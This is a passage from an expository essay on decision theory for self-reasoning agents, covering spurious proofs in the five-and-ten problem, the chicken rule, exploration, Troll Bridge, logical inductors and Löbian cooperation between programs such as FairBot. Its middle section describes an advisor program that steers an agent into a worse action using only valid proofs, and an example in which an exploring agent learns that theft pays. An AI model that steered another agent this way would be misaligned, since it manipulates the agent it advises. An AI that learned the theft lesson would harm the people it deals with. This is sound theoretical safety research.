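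This is a fair defense of the example as a warning to designers, though on this defense the failure depends on details of the code. That dependence is clearer in an agent without the built-in default, which accepts the first proof it finds comparing the two options and tries short proofs before long ones. In the world above, this agent takes the ten because the ordinary proof that taking the ten yields ten is very short. In a more complicated world, its choice would depend on how long the spurious proofs are.

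### A supplier of valid but misleading proofs

In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, described an agent that receives a proof chosen by somebody else. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a family of proposals in which an agent reasons about what follows if its own algorithm returns a given output.) In this case, action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The agent checks whether it has received a valid proof that some action yields a certain amount and that every other action yields no more. If so, it takes that action. If not, it decides by its own means.

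This seems safe because the agent accepts only valid proofs. A program called Q supplies the proof. (It has to be a program because no proof is long enough to contain a full copy of itself along with a statement about how the agent responds to it.) Q searches all possible proofs for one of statement X: "if the agent, on receiving Q's output, takes action 1, it gets 5, and if it takes any other action, it gets at most 5." When Q finds such a proof, it gives it to the agent.

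Suppose X is provable. Then Q finds a proof, the agent checks it and takes action 1, and the payoff is 5. The agent takes no other action, so X's claim about other actions is vacuously true, and X is true. The theory can prove that X is true if X is provable, so by Löb's theorem X is provable. Q therefore finds a proof, and the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10.

In a comment on the post, Vladimir Nesov attributed the danger to Q disregarding the natural proofs that would have led the agent to the better action, and to the agent acting on any valid proof Q supplies. An unbiased search differs from Q only in accepting any proof it finds. Nesov concluded that a source of advice could lead such an agent to take any action without ever supplying an invalid proof. However, Slepnev noted that Q needs exponential time because it lists proofs one by one, and did not know of a faster method.

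More worryingly, a designer could accidentally build something like Q. Suppose the world runs a long computation before the better action yields 10. Proving that the action yields 10 requires working through that computation, and a proof covering a million steps may be enormous. The spurious proof stays about as short as before, because it establishes that the agent takes action 1, in which case the world never runs the computation. A designer might innocently tell the agent to look first at actions that are likely to have short proofs, and the agent might then find the spurious proof first.

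Slepnev adds that if the long computation ended in a payoff of 0 rather than 10, action 1 would be the right choice, and the agent might choose it because of the same spurious proof. A tester who saw only the choice couldn't tell that the reasoning was wrong.

It is less certain how often an honest search would go wrong in this way. Demski and Garrabrant write that when the world is harder to predict, the shortest proof bypasses the hard part and is spurious. But the Löbian argument requires that the agent act on the spurious statement if it is provable, and an agent that acts on the first proof it finds may find a different one first. One reader asked Slepnev whether someone could design a world that makes an honest, shortest-first search find a chosen spurious proof first. Slepnev did not know, and found gaps in another reader's early attempts to construct such a world. The comparison of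 proof lengths therefore makes it plausible that an honest search would go wrong by accident, but only the result about Q is proved.

### Dividing zero by zero

Few agents choose by searching for proofs. Most theories of choice use probabilities, and there certainty about one's own action leads to the division by zero that Emmy faced. Evidential decision theory computes an option's expected value from the probability of each payoff given the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives this conditional probability as a ratio:

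P(payoff given action) = P(payoff and action) / P(action)

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it will take the $10 bill, and knows that it will receive the face value of whichever bill it takes. The probability that it takes the ten and receives $10 is then 0.01. Dividing this by the probability that it takes the ten gives 0.01 / 0.01 = 1, so taking the ten is worth $10. If the agent becomes certain that it will take the $5 bill, the ratio is 0 / 0, and the value of taking the ten is undefined.

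The problem is worst for the perfect reasoners that decision theory is supposed to describe. Pruss (2026), in *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events*, considers an agent that is certain to take whichever option has the higher expected value. The other option then has probability zero and no defined expected value, so the agent cannot make the comparison that was meant to justify its choice.

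Pruss is not satisfied with the obvious reply that nobody is perfectly rational and so every option keeps some small probability. A person choosing between a donut and a year of torture may have no chance of picking the torture, and choosing the donut still looks rational. Some results also require a perfectly rational agent. On the usual reading of Good's theorem, extra information never lowers the expected value of such an agent's choice, under certain independence conditions. This is plainly false for an agent that sometimes blunders. Pruss thinks one could probably restate the theorem as a limit for agents approaching perfect rationality, but would prefer not to need that.

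Another option is to drop the division. Hájek argues that a conditional probability can be well defined even when its condition has probability zero. For example, a dart has zero probability of landing on any exact point of a board, but given that it landed on the exact center, it certainly hit the bull's-eye. One could likewise give the agent a value for taking the ten even when it is certain that it won't. This avoids the 0 / 0 but doesn't determine what the value should be, and an agent that never takes the ten gets no evidence about that value.

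*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows that this lack of evidence can last forever. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a market in which programs trade bets on the statements and the prices serve as probabilities. Suppose one trader begins with most of the money and bets that if the agent takes the five, it will get 5, and that if it takes the ten, it will do worse. The market's prices follow these bets, so the agent takes the five. The bet about the five pays off, and the market cancels the bet about the ten because the agent didn't take the ten. The trader loses nothing and can make the same bets in every round.

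The essay treats this as the same phenomenon as a spurious proof, and the two are closely alike. In both, a bad opinion of the ten keeps the agent from taking it, so nothing ever contradicts the opinion. One difference is that the result for logical inductors shows only that such a market can exist, not that a typical one would behave this way. A commenter points out that a logical inductor could handle this particular problem if it gave probability 1 to everything already proved and kept its probabilities logically consistent. The essay's example stands in for harder cases, where the agent cannot prove what its actions lead to and has to generalize from experience.

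### Whether a little uncertainty helps

The problem may not be limited to idealized worlds, even though real machines can't predict their own actions with complete certainty. A program may have a complete description of its own code and still be unable to predict whether its hardware will work.

A small probability makes the ratio computable, but it can make the result absurd. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an agent that will take the best action only if cosmic rays strike it. In the case of the two bills, suppose the agent expects to take the ten only if radiation has damaged its circuits, and expects such damage to cost it $100 through other mistakes. Its expected payoff given that it takes the ten is then $10 - $100 = -$90, so it takes the five, and its belief that only a damaged agent would take the ten remains accurate. The agent errs by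 treating the damage as a consequence of taking the ten, when it would be a cause.

Uncertainty about the situation does not remove the problem either. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent that is 95 percent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still reason spuriously within that 95 percent.

Several readers proposed a stronger remedy, giving the agent a real, random chance of taking either action. Each action then sometimes happens, so claims about its consequences are no longer vacuously true. Slepnev answered that the world may contain more than one copy of the agent, for instance inside a predictor that simulates it. If all the copies share one source of randomness, the designer has in effect told the agent where its copies are. If each copy has its own source, the agent's random actions give it no information about what the others do, and it must again work out by logic how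 their choices are connected.

In Garrabrant's example, two identical agents each face the two bills, and both get nothing unless they choose alike. Let p be the probability that an agent takes the ten. If the agent reasons that its twin will match it, its expected payoff is 5 + 5p, which favors the ten. If it can also prove, by a Löbian argument, that its twin takes the five, it has a second formula for its expected payoff, 5 - 5p, which favors the five. Because the formulas conflict, the agent falls back on its default. If the default is the five, the twin also takes the five, which makes the claim about the twin true.

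The reader who had suggested the random chance replied that the twin would also have a small random chance, so nobody could prove that it takes the five. That seems to answer the example as Garrabrant set it up. It also supports Slepnev's point, because the remedy works only if the designers have added randomness everywhere the agent's decision occurs. One attraction of reasoning by proof was that it is supposed to find those places by detecting copies of the agent that nobody has marked.

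### Why people take the ten

Konstantin Surkov, another reader, raised perhaps the most natural objection. People reason about their own actions and take the ten without difficulty, so it is unclear what makes their reasoning hard to write down.

Demski replied that people also make absurd predictions about actions they know they won't take. Someone who is sure to take the ten, for example, may conclude that if she had taken the five, she would have to have been blind. This does no harm, because the absurd prediction is about the worse option. The formal agent instead takes the five, knows that it does, and makes its absurd predictions about the ten, which is the better option.

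The reply explains how absurd predictions can be harmless, but not why people so reliably make the better choice. Their success shows that the task is possible, but the method is unknown. Part of the answer may be that people don't derive their choices from a full description of themselves. Another reader said that when he imagined an option, he simply failed to notice that taking it would contradict what he knew about himself. Demski agreed that many people share this intuition, and said the difficulty is specifying such selective blindness so that it reliably gives good results.

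A more skeptical commenter, in *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, thinks that the problem arises only because researchers use the logical "if" where they need the counterfactual one, and that its failure is unsurprising. This diagnosis is surely right as far as it goes. Since a false condition implies anything, the logical "if" can also make an untaken option look better than it is. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that always outputs Low, although the payoffs for High, Med and Low are 3, 2 and 1. An evaluator that searches for proofs can show that the program does not output Med. It follows vacuously that if the program outputs Med, the payoff is 3, and the evaluator may recommend Med as the best choice. But the diagnosis does not explain how to define the counterfactual "if" for a program whose output is determined by logic, where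 a different output is logically impossible.

One candidate solution comes from *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, which proposes that the agent imagine a copy of itself whose decision has been overwritten with "take the ten", and compute what that copy would receive. The copy outputs 10 by construction, so no proof about the original agent's behavior can make the condition false, and the loop never starts. The post motivates this with a professor who would never slash his own tires without an excellent reason. If he infers the value of slashing them from the fact that he did it, he will conclude that it was a good idea. He sees that it would be a nuisance when he instead imagines the act inserted into his present situation.

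This approach handles the two bills. A commenter observed that it is in effect causal decision theory, which also evaluates an act by inserting it from outside, and that it might therefore fail on other problems that proof-based agents were meant to solve. The post itself acknowledges one such failure. An agent of this kind defects against an opponent that reads the agent's code and cooperates only if doing so secures the agent's cooperation, and the opponent defects too.

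A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* points out that the agent also takes the ten if its proof search has no access to its source code. But that again separates the agent from its world, as Alexei was separate from his video game, and Demski and Garrabrant want a theory for agents that have no such separation.

### Which agents the result covers

The failure requires an agent that compares the action it takes with actions it does not take. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, Fallenstein contrasts this with an agent that only needs its action to be good enough. Suppose an agent takes an action once it has proved that the action pays at least $7. If it proved this about the five, it would take the five and receive only $5, so the proved statement would be false, which is impossible in a sound theory. Because the agent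 only acts on statements about the action it takes, it never relies on a conditional that is true only because the action is not taken.

Fallenstein shows that realistic agents can still make this mistake, even though they can rarely prove that an action is the best one available. Many practical designs take a fallback option unless they can prove that some alternative is better. Such an agent can justify switching to a worse alternative by claiming that the fallback would lead to a bad outcome. The claim is vacuously true because the agent won't take the fallback. The agent in Demski and Garrabrant's example is of this type, and its fallback is to take the ten.

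The proofs establish that certain agents, with correct information and valid logic, take the worse option because of what they can prove about themselves, but not how common such agents are. The Löbian result does not apply to a system that doesn't act on proofs about its own code, and a language model ordinarily doesn't, although such a system might still form bad expectations about actions it never tries. Soares and Fallenstein's proof-based procedure could not run on any computer, since it needs an oracle that can tell whether a proof exists. They offer it as a definition of a good choice because they think engineers can't have much confidence in a practical shortcut until someone can specify what it approximates.

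Demski and Garrabrant, too, aimed to expose a confusion rather than forecast failures. A contributor to the discussion page *Loeb's theorem* recalls that obstacles of this kind were a major focus at MIRI from about 2011 to 2016 and became much less important after logical inductors were invented. But the market with one dominant trader suggests that logical inductors changed the form of the problem more than they removed it. According to the reference entry *5-and-10*, whether a particular algorithm is vulnerable depends on the details of what it may deduce about itself.

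## Proofs about restricting self-knowledge to protect the choice

If a program takes the five because of something it can deduce about itself, its designers could try to find the harmful knowledge and withhold it. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, traced the harm to the program's knowledge of the order in which it searches for proofs.

His agent considers one bill at a time and tries out possible payoffs for it in a fixed order. For the ten, it might look first for a proof of "if I take the ten, I get 0", then for a proof of "if I take the ten, I get 5", and so on. It records the first payoff it can prove. After doing this for each bill, it takes the one with the higher recorded payoff.

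Suppose this agent can prove that it will not take the ten. Every statement about what the ten would pay is then vacuously true, and the agent can prove all of them, so it records whichever payoff it tries first. If that payoff is 0, it takes the five. The Löbian argument that the agent takes the five must therefore show that the agent finds a proof that the ten pays 0 before any other proof about the ten, not just that such a proof exists. The theory cannot prove this without information about the search order.

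But the search order is part of the source code, so an agent that has its code will normally know the order too. Vladimir Nesov had already suggested a different remedy in 2011, which is to hide from the agent what it is about to do.

### The chicken rule

Under Nesov's chicken rule, an agent immediately takes any action that it can prove it will not take. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev built the rule into an agent that works in three steps:

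1. If the theory proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a payoff that provably follows if the agent takes it.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

The oracle in the title is an imaginary device that reports whether a statement has a proof, so the agent never has to stop a search early.

An agent never carries out step 1 if its theory is sound, meaning that the theory proves only true statements. If the theory proved that the agent does not take the ten, step 1 would make the agent take it, and the theory would have proved something false. The same argument applies to the five, so a sound theory contains no such proof about either bill.

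This also prevents spurious proofs. The text of WORLD is enough to prove that taking the ten pays 10. If the theory also proved that taking the ten pays 0, it could prove that the agent does not take the ten, which it cannot do. So the agent finds only the true payoffs and takes the ten.

The agent cannot complete this reasoning itself, because the reasoning assumes that the theory is sound, which the theory cannot prove. An outsider who trusts the theory can predict that the agent will take the ten. The agent cannot prove this before it acts, but it still has its full source code and the correct payoff for each bill, so the rule hides very little from it.

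*A solution to spurious counterfactuals* describes a version that needs no oracle. Its agent searches proofs in order of length. For each action, it stops at the length where it first proves a payoff. If it finds a proof that it will not take the action before then, it takes the action at once. Suppose the shortest proof of a payoff has 1,000 steps. Then no proof of 1,000 steps or fewer can show that the agent avoids the action, because the agent would have found that proof and made its conclusion false by taking the action. A longer proof may exist, but the agent does not search that far. Designers can extend the search by a margin of, say, 100 steps if they accept that it will be slower.

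The essay also offers a joke version for people, in which anyone who concludes they would definitely not do something must do it immediately. It recommends listing acceptable options first. Designers of real machines would need similar advice, since a reasoner that sometimes reaches false conclusions about itself would sometimes carry out step 1.

### How the search order determines the choice

Benson-Tilsen's theorem covers worlds where the payoff depends only on the action taken and the theory can prove each action's true payoff. His agent has an oracle but no separate chicken step. Predicting its choice requires two numbers for each action, the true payoff and the payoff the agent tries first (its "first guess").

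One action dominates another if its true payoff and its first guess are both higher than the other action's first guess. Benson-Tilsen proved that the agent takes the only action that both dominates every better-paying action and is not dominated by any worse-paying action. A tie-break rule applies when numbers are equal.

With two bills, the agent takes the five exactly when its first guess for the ten is lower than both $5 and its first guess for the five.

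| First guess for the five | First guess for the ten | Bill the agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Five |
| 5 | 10 | Ten |
| 0 | 3 | Ten |
| Infinity | Infinity | Ten |

In the first row, the five's true payoff and first guess are both 5, which is higher than 0, so the five dominates the ten. The proof behind this uses Löb's theorem. If the agent can prove that it will not take the ten, it records 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, so it does not take the ten. The theory can prove this conditional, so it also proves that the agent will not take the ten.

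In the last row, the agent first tries infinity for each bill, a symbol that ranks above every number. No true payoff is higher than infinity, so neither bill dominates the other, and the agent takes the bill that pays more. The infinite guess works like the chicken rule. If the agent could prove that it would not take the ten, it would record an infinite payoff for the ten and take it, and its theory would have proved a falsehood. (A sound theory could not also rule out the five, since the agent has to take one of them.)

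In the third row, the agent makes the right choice for a bad reason. It proves that it will not take the five, records a payoff of 0 for that option, and takes the ten.

Benson-Tilsen then asked which first guesses are always safe if the designer knows the possible actions and payoffs but not which payoff belongs to which action. His corollary is that the agent is guaranteed to make the best choice only if the first guess for every action is infinity, or the highest possible payoff if there is one. For example, suppose the designer uses 100 as the first guess for each of two boxes, and ties go to the left one. If the left box holds $200 and the right box holds $1,000, the agent proves that it will not take the right box, records 100 for it, and takes the $200.

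The corollary complicates Benson-Tilsen's diagnosis. The agent that tries infinity first knows its search order just as well as the agent that takes the five. The first agent is safe because its search order stops it from ever proving which action it will avoid.

### Whether the agent has to sabotage itself

Benson-Tilsen disliked this approach because an agent playing chicken seemed to him to deliberately sabotage its own self-knowledge. He also did not know whether such an agent would keep the rule if it could edit its code. If the agent deleted the rule because that code never runs, it would lose the rule's protection.

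He later replaced the paper with a more general result that makes no assumption about search order. It concerns agents that learn about their world only by asking an oracle which payoffs provably follow from their actions. Suppose such an agent always halts, whatever the oracle answers, and takes the best action in every simple world, one that only assigns a payoff to each action. Then the agent must follow the chicken rule, and if the rule is never triggered, it must take the action with the highest provable payoff. Designers can vary only the order in which the agent checks the actions.

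The argument is roughly that if an agent does not apply the rule to some action, the theory can use Löb's theorem to prove from the agent's code that the agent never takes that action. The proof does not depend on the action's payoff, so the agent still would not take it if the payoff were raised to a million dollars.

This is a good reason to regard the loss of self-knowledge as inherent in the whole approach, since no cleverer program of the same type could avoid it. But the result does not cover agents that work out payoffs in some other way. It also does not cover worlds with several oracle-using agents, where one agent may be unable to prove anything about what another's oracle will report.

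For agents that use probabilities, the obvious counterpart of the rule is to take any action to which they assign probability zero. Benson-Tilsen warned that in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical theories, this version might raise the action's probability only from zero to an infinitesimal. Agents that learn from experience need to try their actions more often than that.

### Exploration the agent cannot foresee

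An agent using epsilon-exploration acts at random in a small share of its decisions, such as 1 percent, so it gets evidence about actions it would otherwise never take. In the market with one dominant trader, exploration makes the agent sometimes take the ten, and the trader loses its bets that the ten pays badly. According to *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, the agent eventually takes the ten in all but a small share of rounds.

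Demski and Garrabrant stress that the agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. If it could, it might treat ordinary rounds as a separate kind of situation and learn nothing about them from its random exploration. They suggest having the agent switch to another action whenever it becomes too confident about what it will do, which is close to a chicken rule for probabilities.

Exploration can be dangerous. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of pressing a certain button at each decision has a 63 percent chance of pressing it within the first thousand decisions, even if the button destroys the world. An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploring when others are predicting what it will do.

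Demski and Garrabrant imagine an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it. A random theft may go well, because the interviewer cannot foresee it or sees no point in punishing an isolated anomaly, so the agent may conclude that stealing is a good choice. But if stealing were its normal behavior, the interviewer would see this in the code and not trust it with the job.

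The same thing can happen with the two bills. Suppose the agent receives the bill it takes, plus $100 if a predictor expected it to take the five. The predictor has the same information as the agent, so it cannot foresee exploration either. As long as the agent usually takes the five, it receives $105 for doing so and $110 when it explores the ten, so it switches to the ten. The predictor soon expects this, and the agent receives only $10. Exploring the five now yields $5, so the agent's experience gives it no reason to switch back.

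In both cases, the unpredictability that lets the agent learn about an action also separates that action from its usual consequences. More data would not help, because each random trial measures what happens when the agent acts out of character.

### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge* presents a problem, worked out by Sam Eisenstat, that defeats the chicken rule more directly. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10 if it crosses safely, or go through a stream, which is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of -10, if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. In the first version, crossing counts as dumb if the agent's theory is inconsistent.

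The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. Let P be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets -10". The theory can reason like this:

1. Suppose P is provable and the agent crosses.
2. Given its code, the agent must have proved that crossing pays 10, or at least 0.
3. That proof and P together imply that the agent does not cross. But it does cross, and the theory can confirm this by following the code. The theory is therefore inconsistent.
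4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets -10.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.

The agent now has proofs that crossing yields -10 and that taking the stream yields 0, so it takes the stream. Its theory is consistent, so the bridge would have held.

One could defend the decision in this version, because crossing is safe only if the theory is consistent, and the agent cannot prove that it is. The essay objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode, though doubt would have been reasonable.

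When the agent reasons with probabilities, the decision itself is wrong. Suppose the agent takes any action to which it gives probability zero, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected payoff, choosing the stream in a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it gave crossing probability zero. An agent that thought there was a 40 percent chance of an explosion would expect a payoff of 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 10 = 2 from crossing, and should cross.

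The agent never makes this calculation. If it had a proof that crossing yields -10, it would expect -10 and could cross only through the probability-zero rule, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent therefore has such a proof. It becomes certain of the bad outcome, however unlikely an explosion seemed before. It would still refuse to cross if the explosion reduced its score by only a millionth of a point.

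The chicken rule causes this. Once the agent settles on the stream, the only logically conceivable cases in which it crosses the bridge are those where the rule fires, which can happen only if the agent's logic has failed. The agent judges crossing by those cases alone. Much like the agent that thought only a cosmic ray could make it take the ten, it mistakes a sign that something is wrong with it for a consequence of the action.

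A commenter thought the reasoning was quite sane when put in plain words. If I cross, I must have proved that my logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do, so I had better not cross. The reply compares the agent to a chess player, who has to judge a move by working out what follows from it, without first assuming that only a mad player would make it. Otherwise she may avoid a good move because it looks mad, when it looks mad only because she avoids it. This seems right about chess, but the troll punishes faulty logic, so the assumption of madness is relevant to the agent's payoff.

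Another objection is that the argument depends on details of the agent's code, such as how it breaks ties. The troll's conditions can be adjusted to match a different agent, but a troll tailored to a particular agent is weak evidence that real agents will meet such a problem. A single counterexample is still enough to refute the claim that the chicken rule always yields sensible action counterfactuals.

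The problem is also specific to agents that reason about proofs. A troll could punish a simple reinforcement learner, a program that learns only from rewards, whenever it crossed the bridge to explore. But a learner that initially assigned a high value to crossing would cross from the start and be rewarded each time. An agent that accepts the Löbian proof refuses to cross, whatever its starting beliefs.

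### Logical inductors at the bridge

Proof search either finds a proof or fails, so an agent with degrees of belief about unproved mathematics might do better. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced logical inductors, whose market prices serve as probabilities for mathematical statements, including statements about those same probabilities. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety* that the prices must not let any reasonably fast trader with limited risk make unlimited profit.

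According to *Troll Bridge*, an exploring agent of this kind also fails. It may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 points per crossing, until it notices the Löbian proof and stops. The essay omits the argument for this case. An earlier essay, *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018), examined several versions and reached more cautious conclusions.

A logical inductor that assigns a statement 100 percent probability as soon as it finds a proof probably does stop crossing. The standard version appears able to fail too, because of a loophole in how it limits traders' budgets. Once a statement has a proof, a trader can buy unlimited shares in it, because it can't lose money in any remaining possibility. A proof that the bridge explodes would therefore move the market price enough to stop the agent from crossing, and Löb's theorem needs this implication from proof to not crossing.

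The loophole also undermines the earlier claim that a dominant trader can keep an agent taking the five forever. When a proof appears that the ten pays 10, a small trader can bet an enormous sum on it and overwhelm the dominant one. *Passing Troll Bridge* therefore treats the published argument for that claim as invalid, but still states a strong suspicion that the order of proofs could be arranged so that a logical inductor settles on either bill.

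The essay then constructs a market that leads the agent to cross. In its version, a safe crossing pays 1, an explosion pays 0, and staying put pays 0.5. The market limits the size of each trader's bets and includes a well-funded trader that buys shares in a safe crossing whenever they cost less than 51 cents. This keeps the expected value of crossing above 0.5. The crossings succeed except when the agent explores, so the trader usually profits. A sudden proof that crossing leads to an explosion would not immediately change the agent's mind, so the Löbian argument fails.

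The author calls this solution hacky, and it relies on an unproved claim that the helpful trader, playing a favorable game with a much larger bankroll, will almost certainly keep its lead. The market is not strictly a logical inductor, because some traders can exploit it, but it keeps the good properties proved in the original paper.

Demski objects in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) that the method seems unprincipled. Tying beliefs more closely to proofs normally makes an agent harder to exploit, but here it would make the agent stop crossing the bridge. This is a serious objection to using the market as a general design. The market does still show that an agent with sensible beliefs about logic need not refuse to cross.

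### Treating the agent's own action as a free variable

The chicken rule prevents the agent from proving what it will do. Alternatively, a designer can make that question irrelevant by rewriting WORLD as a function that takes an action as input and returns it as output. An input of 5 returns 5, and an input of 10 returns 10. The agent takes the 10 without considering any statement about what its own code outputs, so no such statement can be vacuously true.

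Benson-Tilsen acknowledged that his agent could get correct payoffs in much the same way, by substituting every possible policy for the agent. He used the harder method to understand agents that can recognize copies of themselves by logical deduction. An agent that uses the free variable loses that ability, which can be a serious drawback.

Slepnev's 2011 agent was designed for Newcomb's problem. One box contains $1,000. A second box contains $1 million if a simulation of the agent takes only that box, and is empty otherwise. The agent can take the second box or both. By reasoning about its own code, the agent proves that taking only the second box yields $1 million and that taking both yields $1,000, so it takes only the second.

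Suppose the designer replaces the agent's actual choice with a variable but leaves the simulation unchanged. Whatever the second box contains, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking just the second. The agent takes both and its simulation does the same, so the agent receives only $1,000.

The designer could put the same variable in both places, but would first have to find them. A commenter on Slepnev's post observed that anyone who can locate all the copies has already solved the problem. Demski and Garrabrant similarly explain why the right answer looks obvious from outside. When people describe a decision problem and then consider different agents for it, they have already separated the agent from the rest of the world, which is most of the work of solving the problem.

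Researchers have tried to make this division less arbitrary. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* compares proof search with graphical models, which represent a world as a network of variables that depend on each other. Jessica Taylor's *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* considers letting the agent's source code vary with its policy, so that an agent imagining a different action also imagines having different code. The action then doesn't contradict the code, but the imagined code may contradict what the programmers wrote.

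Demski's own proposal separates the agent's estimates of what its actions would cause from its ordinary conditional beliefs. Suppose the agent at the bridge has learned to expect 10 from crossing. Even if it had a proof that crossing yields -10, it could keep its estimate of 10 and cross anyway, and the bridge would hold. Since such a proof would no longer cause the bridge to collapse, the Löbian argument would never produce it.

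Demski argues that this separation can also harm the agent, because if the two kinds of expectation differ in practice, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that is certain to lose it money. He proposes letting the expectations differ in purely hypothetical cases while making them agree about what really happens. He thinks this is likely to work, but he has not constructed an agent that does it.

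### Weakening the logic

Both the spurious proof and the proof that the bridge explodes rely on Löb's theorem. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) presents logics of belief and knowledge in which the theorem does not hold. He is concerned that many standard logics become inconsistent when agents can reason about self-referential sentences. For example, an agent that believes its beliefs are consistent would, by Löb's theorem, come to believe a contradiction. He does not discuss the two bills.

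Among other things, Löb's proof needs positive introspection, the principle that an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it. In the proof about theories, this appears as the step from "B is provable" to "it is provable that B is provable". Ahrenbach's logics drop the principle and instead require that an agent believe a statement only if, as far as it can tell, it might know the statement is true.

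An agent of this kind could believe something without believing that it does, so this repair also restricts self-knowledge. The repair would also be hard to apply to the programs that take the five. They act on proofs in Peano Arithmetic, and checking a proof is a finite calculation that Peano Arithmetic can describe and verify. To remove positive introspection, designers would have to replace the theory with a weaker one or make the agent act on something other than provability.

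Without Löb's theorem, programs would also lose a way to cooperate. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Levine describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. If two FairBots could prove that they both cooperate, they would both cooperate. By Löb's theorem, they can therefore prove it, so they both cooperate. The same form of argument leads the other agent to take the five.

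*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches to prove that a similar program cooperates with its copy. The paper's other methods do not help there, because the statement the program tries to prove is true only if its search succeeds. Ahrenbach leaves open whether agents that use his logics would cooperate or defect. They might still cooperate by other means that Levine describes, such as checking that their source code is identical or simulating each other. However, a program that requires identical code will not cooperate with an equivalent program whose code is formatted differently.

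## Mathematical models in which self-knowledge helps

An agent can gain from reasoning about itself. For example, the Löbian reasoning that costs one program five dollars allows two others to cooperate. Researchers have worked out such gains in detail for programs that read each other's code, where each does better because the other can predict it. They have also studied agents that learn to predict their own later choices and so don't have to plan every step in advance.

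### How two copies of FairBot cooperate

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* uses these payoffs for a Prisoner's Dilemma:

| Player's choice | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | -1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

Defecting always earns a player 1 more than cooperating, so two players who meet once and choose independently both defect and get 0, although they would each have got 2 if both had cooperated.

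Suppose each player instead submits a program that can read the other program's code before it chooses. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will. Löb's theorem implies that two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, even though each seems to be waiting for the other.

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Then each copy finds a proof that its opponent cooperates.
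3. Each copy's code makes it cooperate, so P is true.
4. The theory can carry out this reasoning from the text of the program alone, so it proves that if P is provable, P is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves P.
6. Each copy finds the proof and cooperates, and each player gets 2.

The spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem concerns an action that the agent never takes, whereas FairBot relies on a claim about what its opponent does. If its theory proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Cooperation between two FairBots is also stable, because a player who switches to a program that defects gets at most 0 instead of 2.

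### The same result with a limited search

FairBot would search forever if no proof existed. A practical version needs to limit its search, for example to proofs of at most k symbols. Researchers call one such program DupocBot, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation".

Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that copies of DupocBot can cooperate despite the limit on proof length. The theory first proves a general statement: for every k, if there is a proof of at most k symbols that DupocBot cooperates with its copy, then it does cooperate. The bounded theorem then guarantees that DupocBot can find such a proof when k is above some threshold. Because the general statement covers every k at once, the copies don't need an endless chain of proofs about each other's proofs, which could not fit into k symbols.

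The proof is short enough because the general argument has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular limit k adds little more than the digits of k. Writing a limit of one million takes only 20 binary digits. The theory must also confirm its own short proofs with little work. Earlier work assumed that the effort needed to confirm a proof grows in proportion to the proof's length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* replaces this assumption with a proof that the effort grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16, and a computer has checked the whole argument.

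That is enough for the theorem, but the threshold could be enormous. Even if the proofs to confirm were only as long as k written in binary, the sixteenth power of that length would exceed k until k reached roughly 10^32. The real proofs may be far shorter than the bound allows. Still, the result shows only that two copies cooperate when the limit is large enough, and does not give a limit that an engineer could use.

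The outcome also depends on what the program does when its search fails. CupodBot, for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", sounds more generous than DupocBot because it gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt. In fact, two copies of CupodBot defect. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so by the same Löbian argument the proof exists. For large enough k, the programs earn these payoffs:

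| Program | Against DupocBot | Against CupodBot | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| CupodBot | -1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Researchers had not known what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. The new proof swaps the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout both programs. Neither program refers to payoffs, so every proof about them remains valid and the same length after the swap. The swap turns each program into the other, so they must choose opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

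The outcomes of other pairings are still unknown. One program in the collection cooperates with everyone except CupodBot. It cooperates with DupocBot only because it searches for a proof that it is facing CupodBot and finds none. DupocBot can cooperate in return only if it finds a proof that this search fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof fits within the same limit. Löb's theorem helps when finding a proof makes its conclusion true, but it doesn't help a program prove that another program will find no proof.

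### When designers want to prevent cooperation

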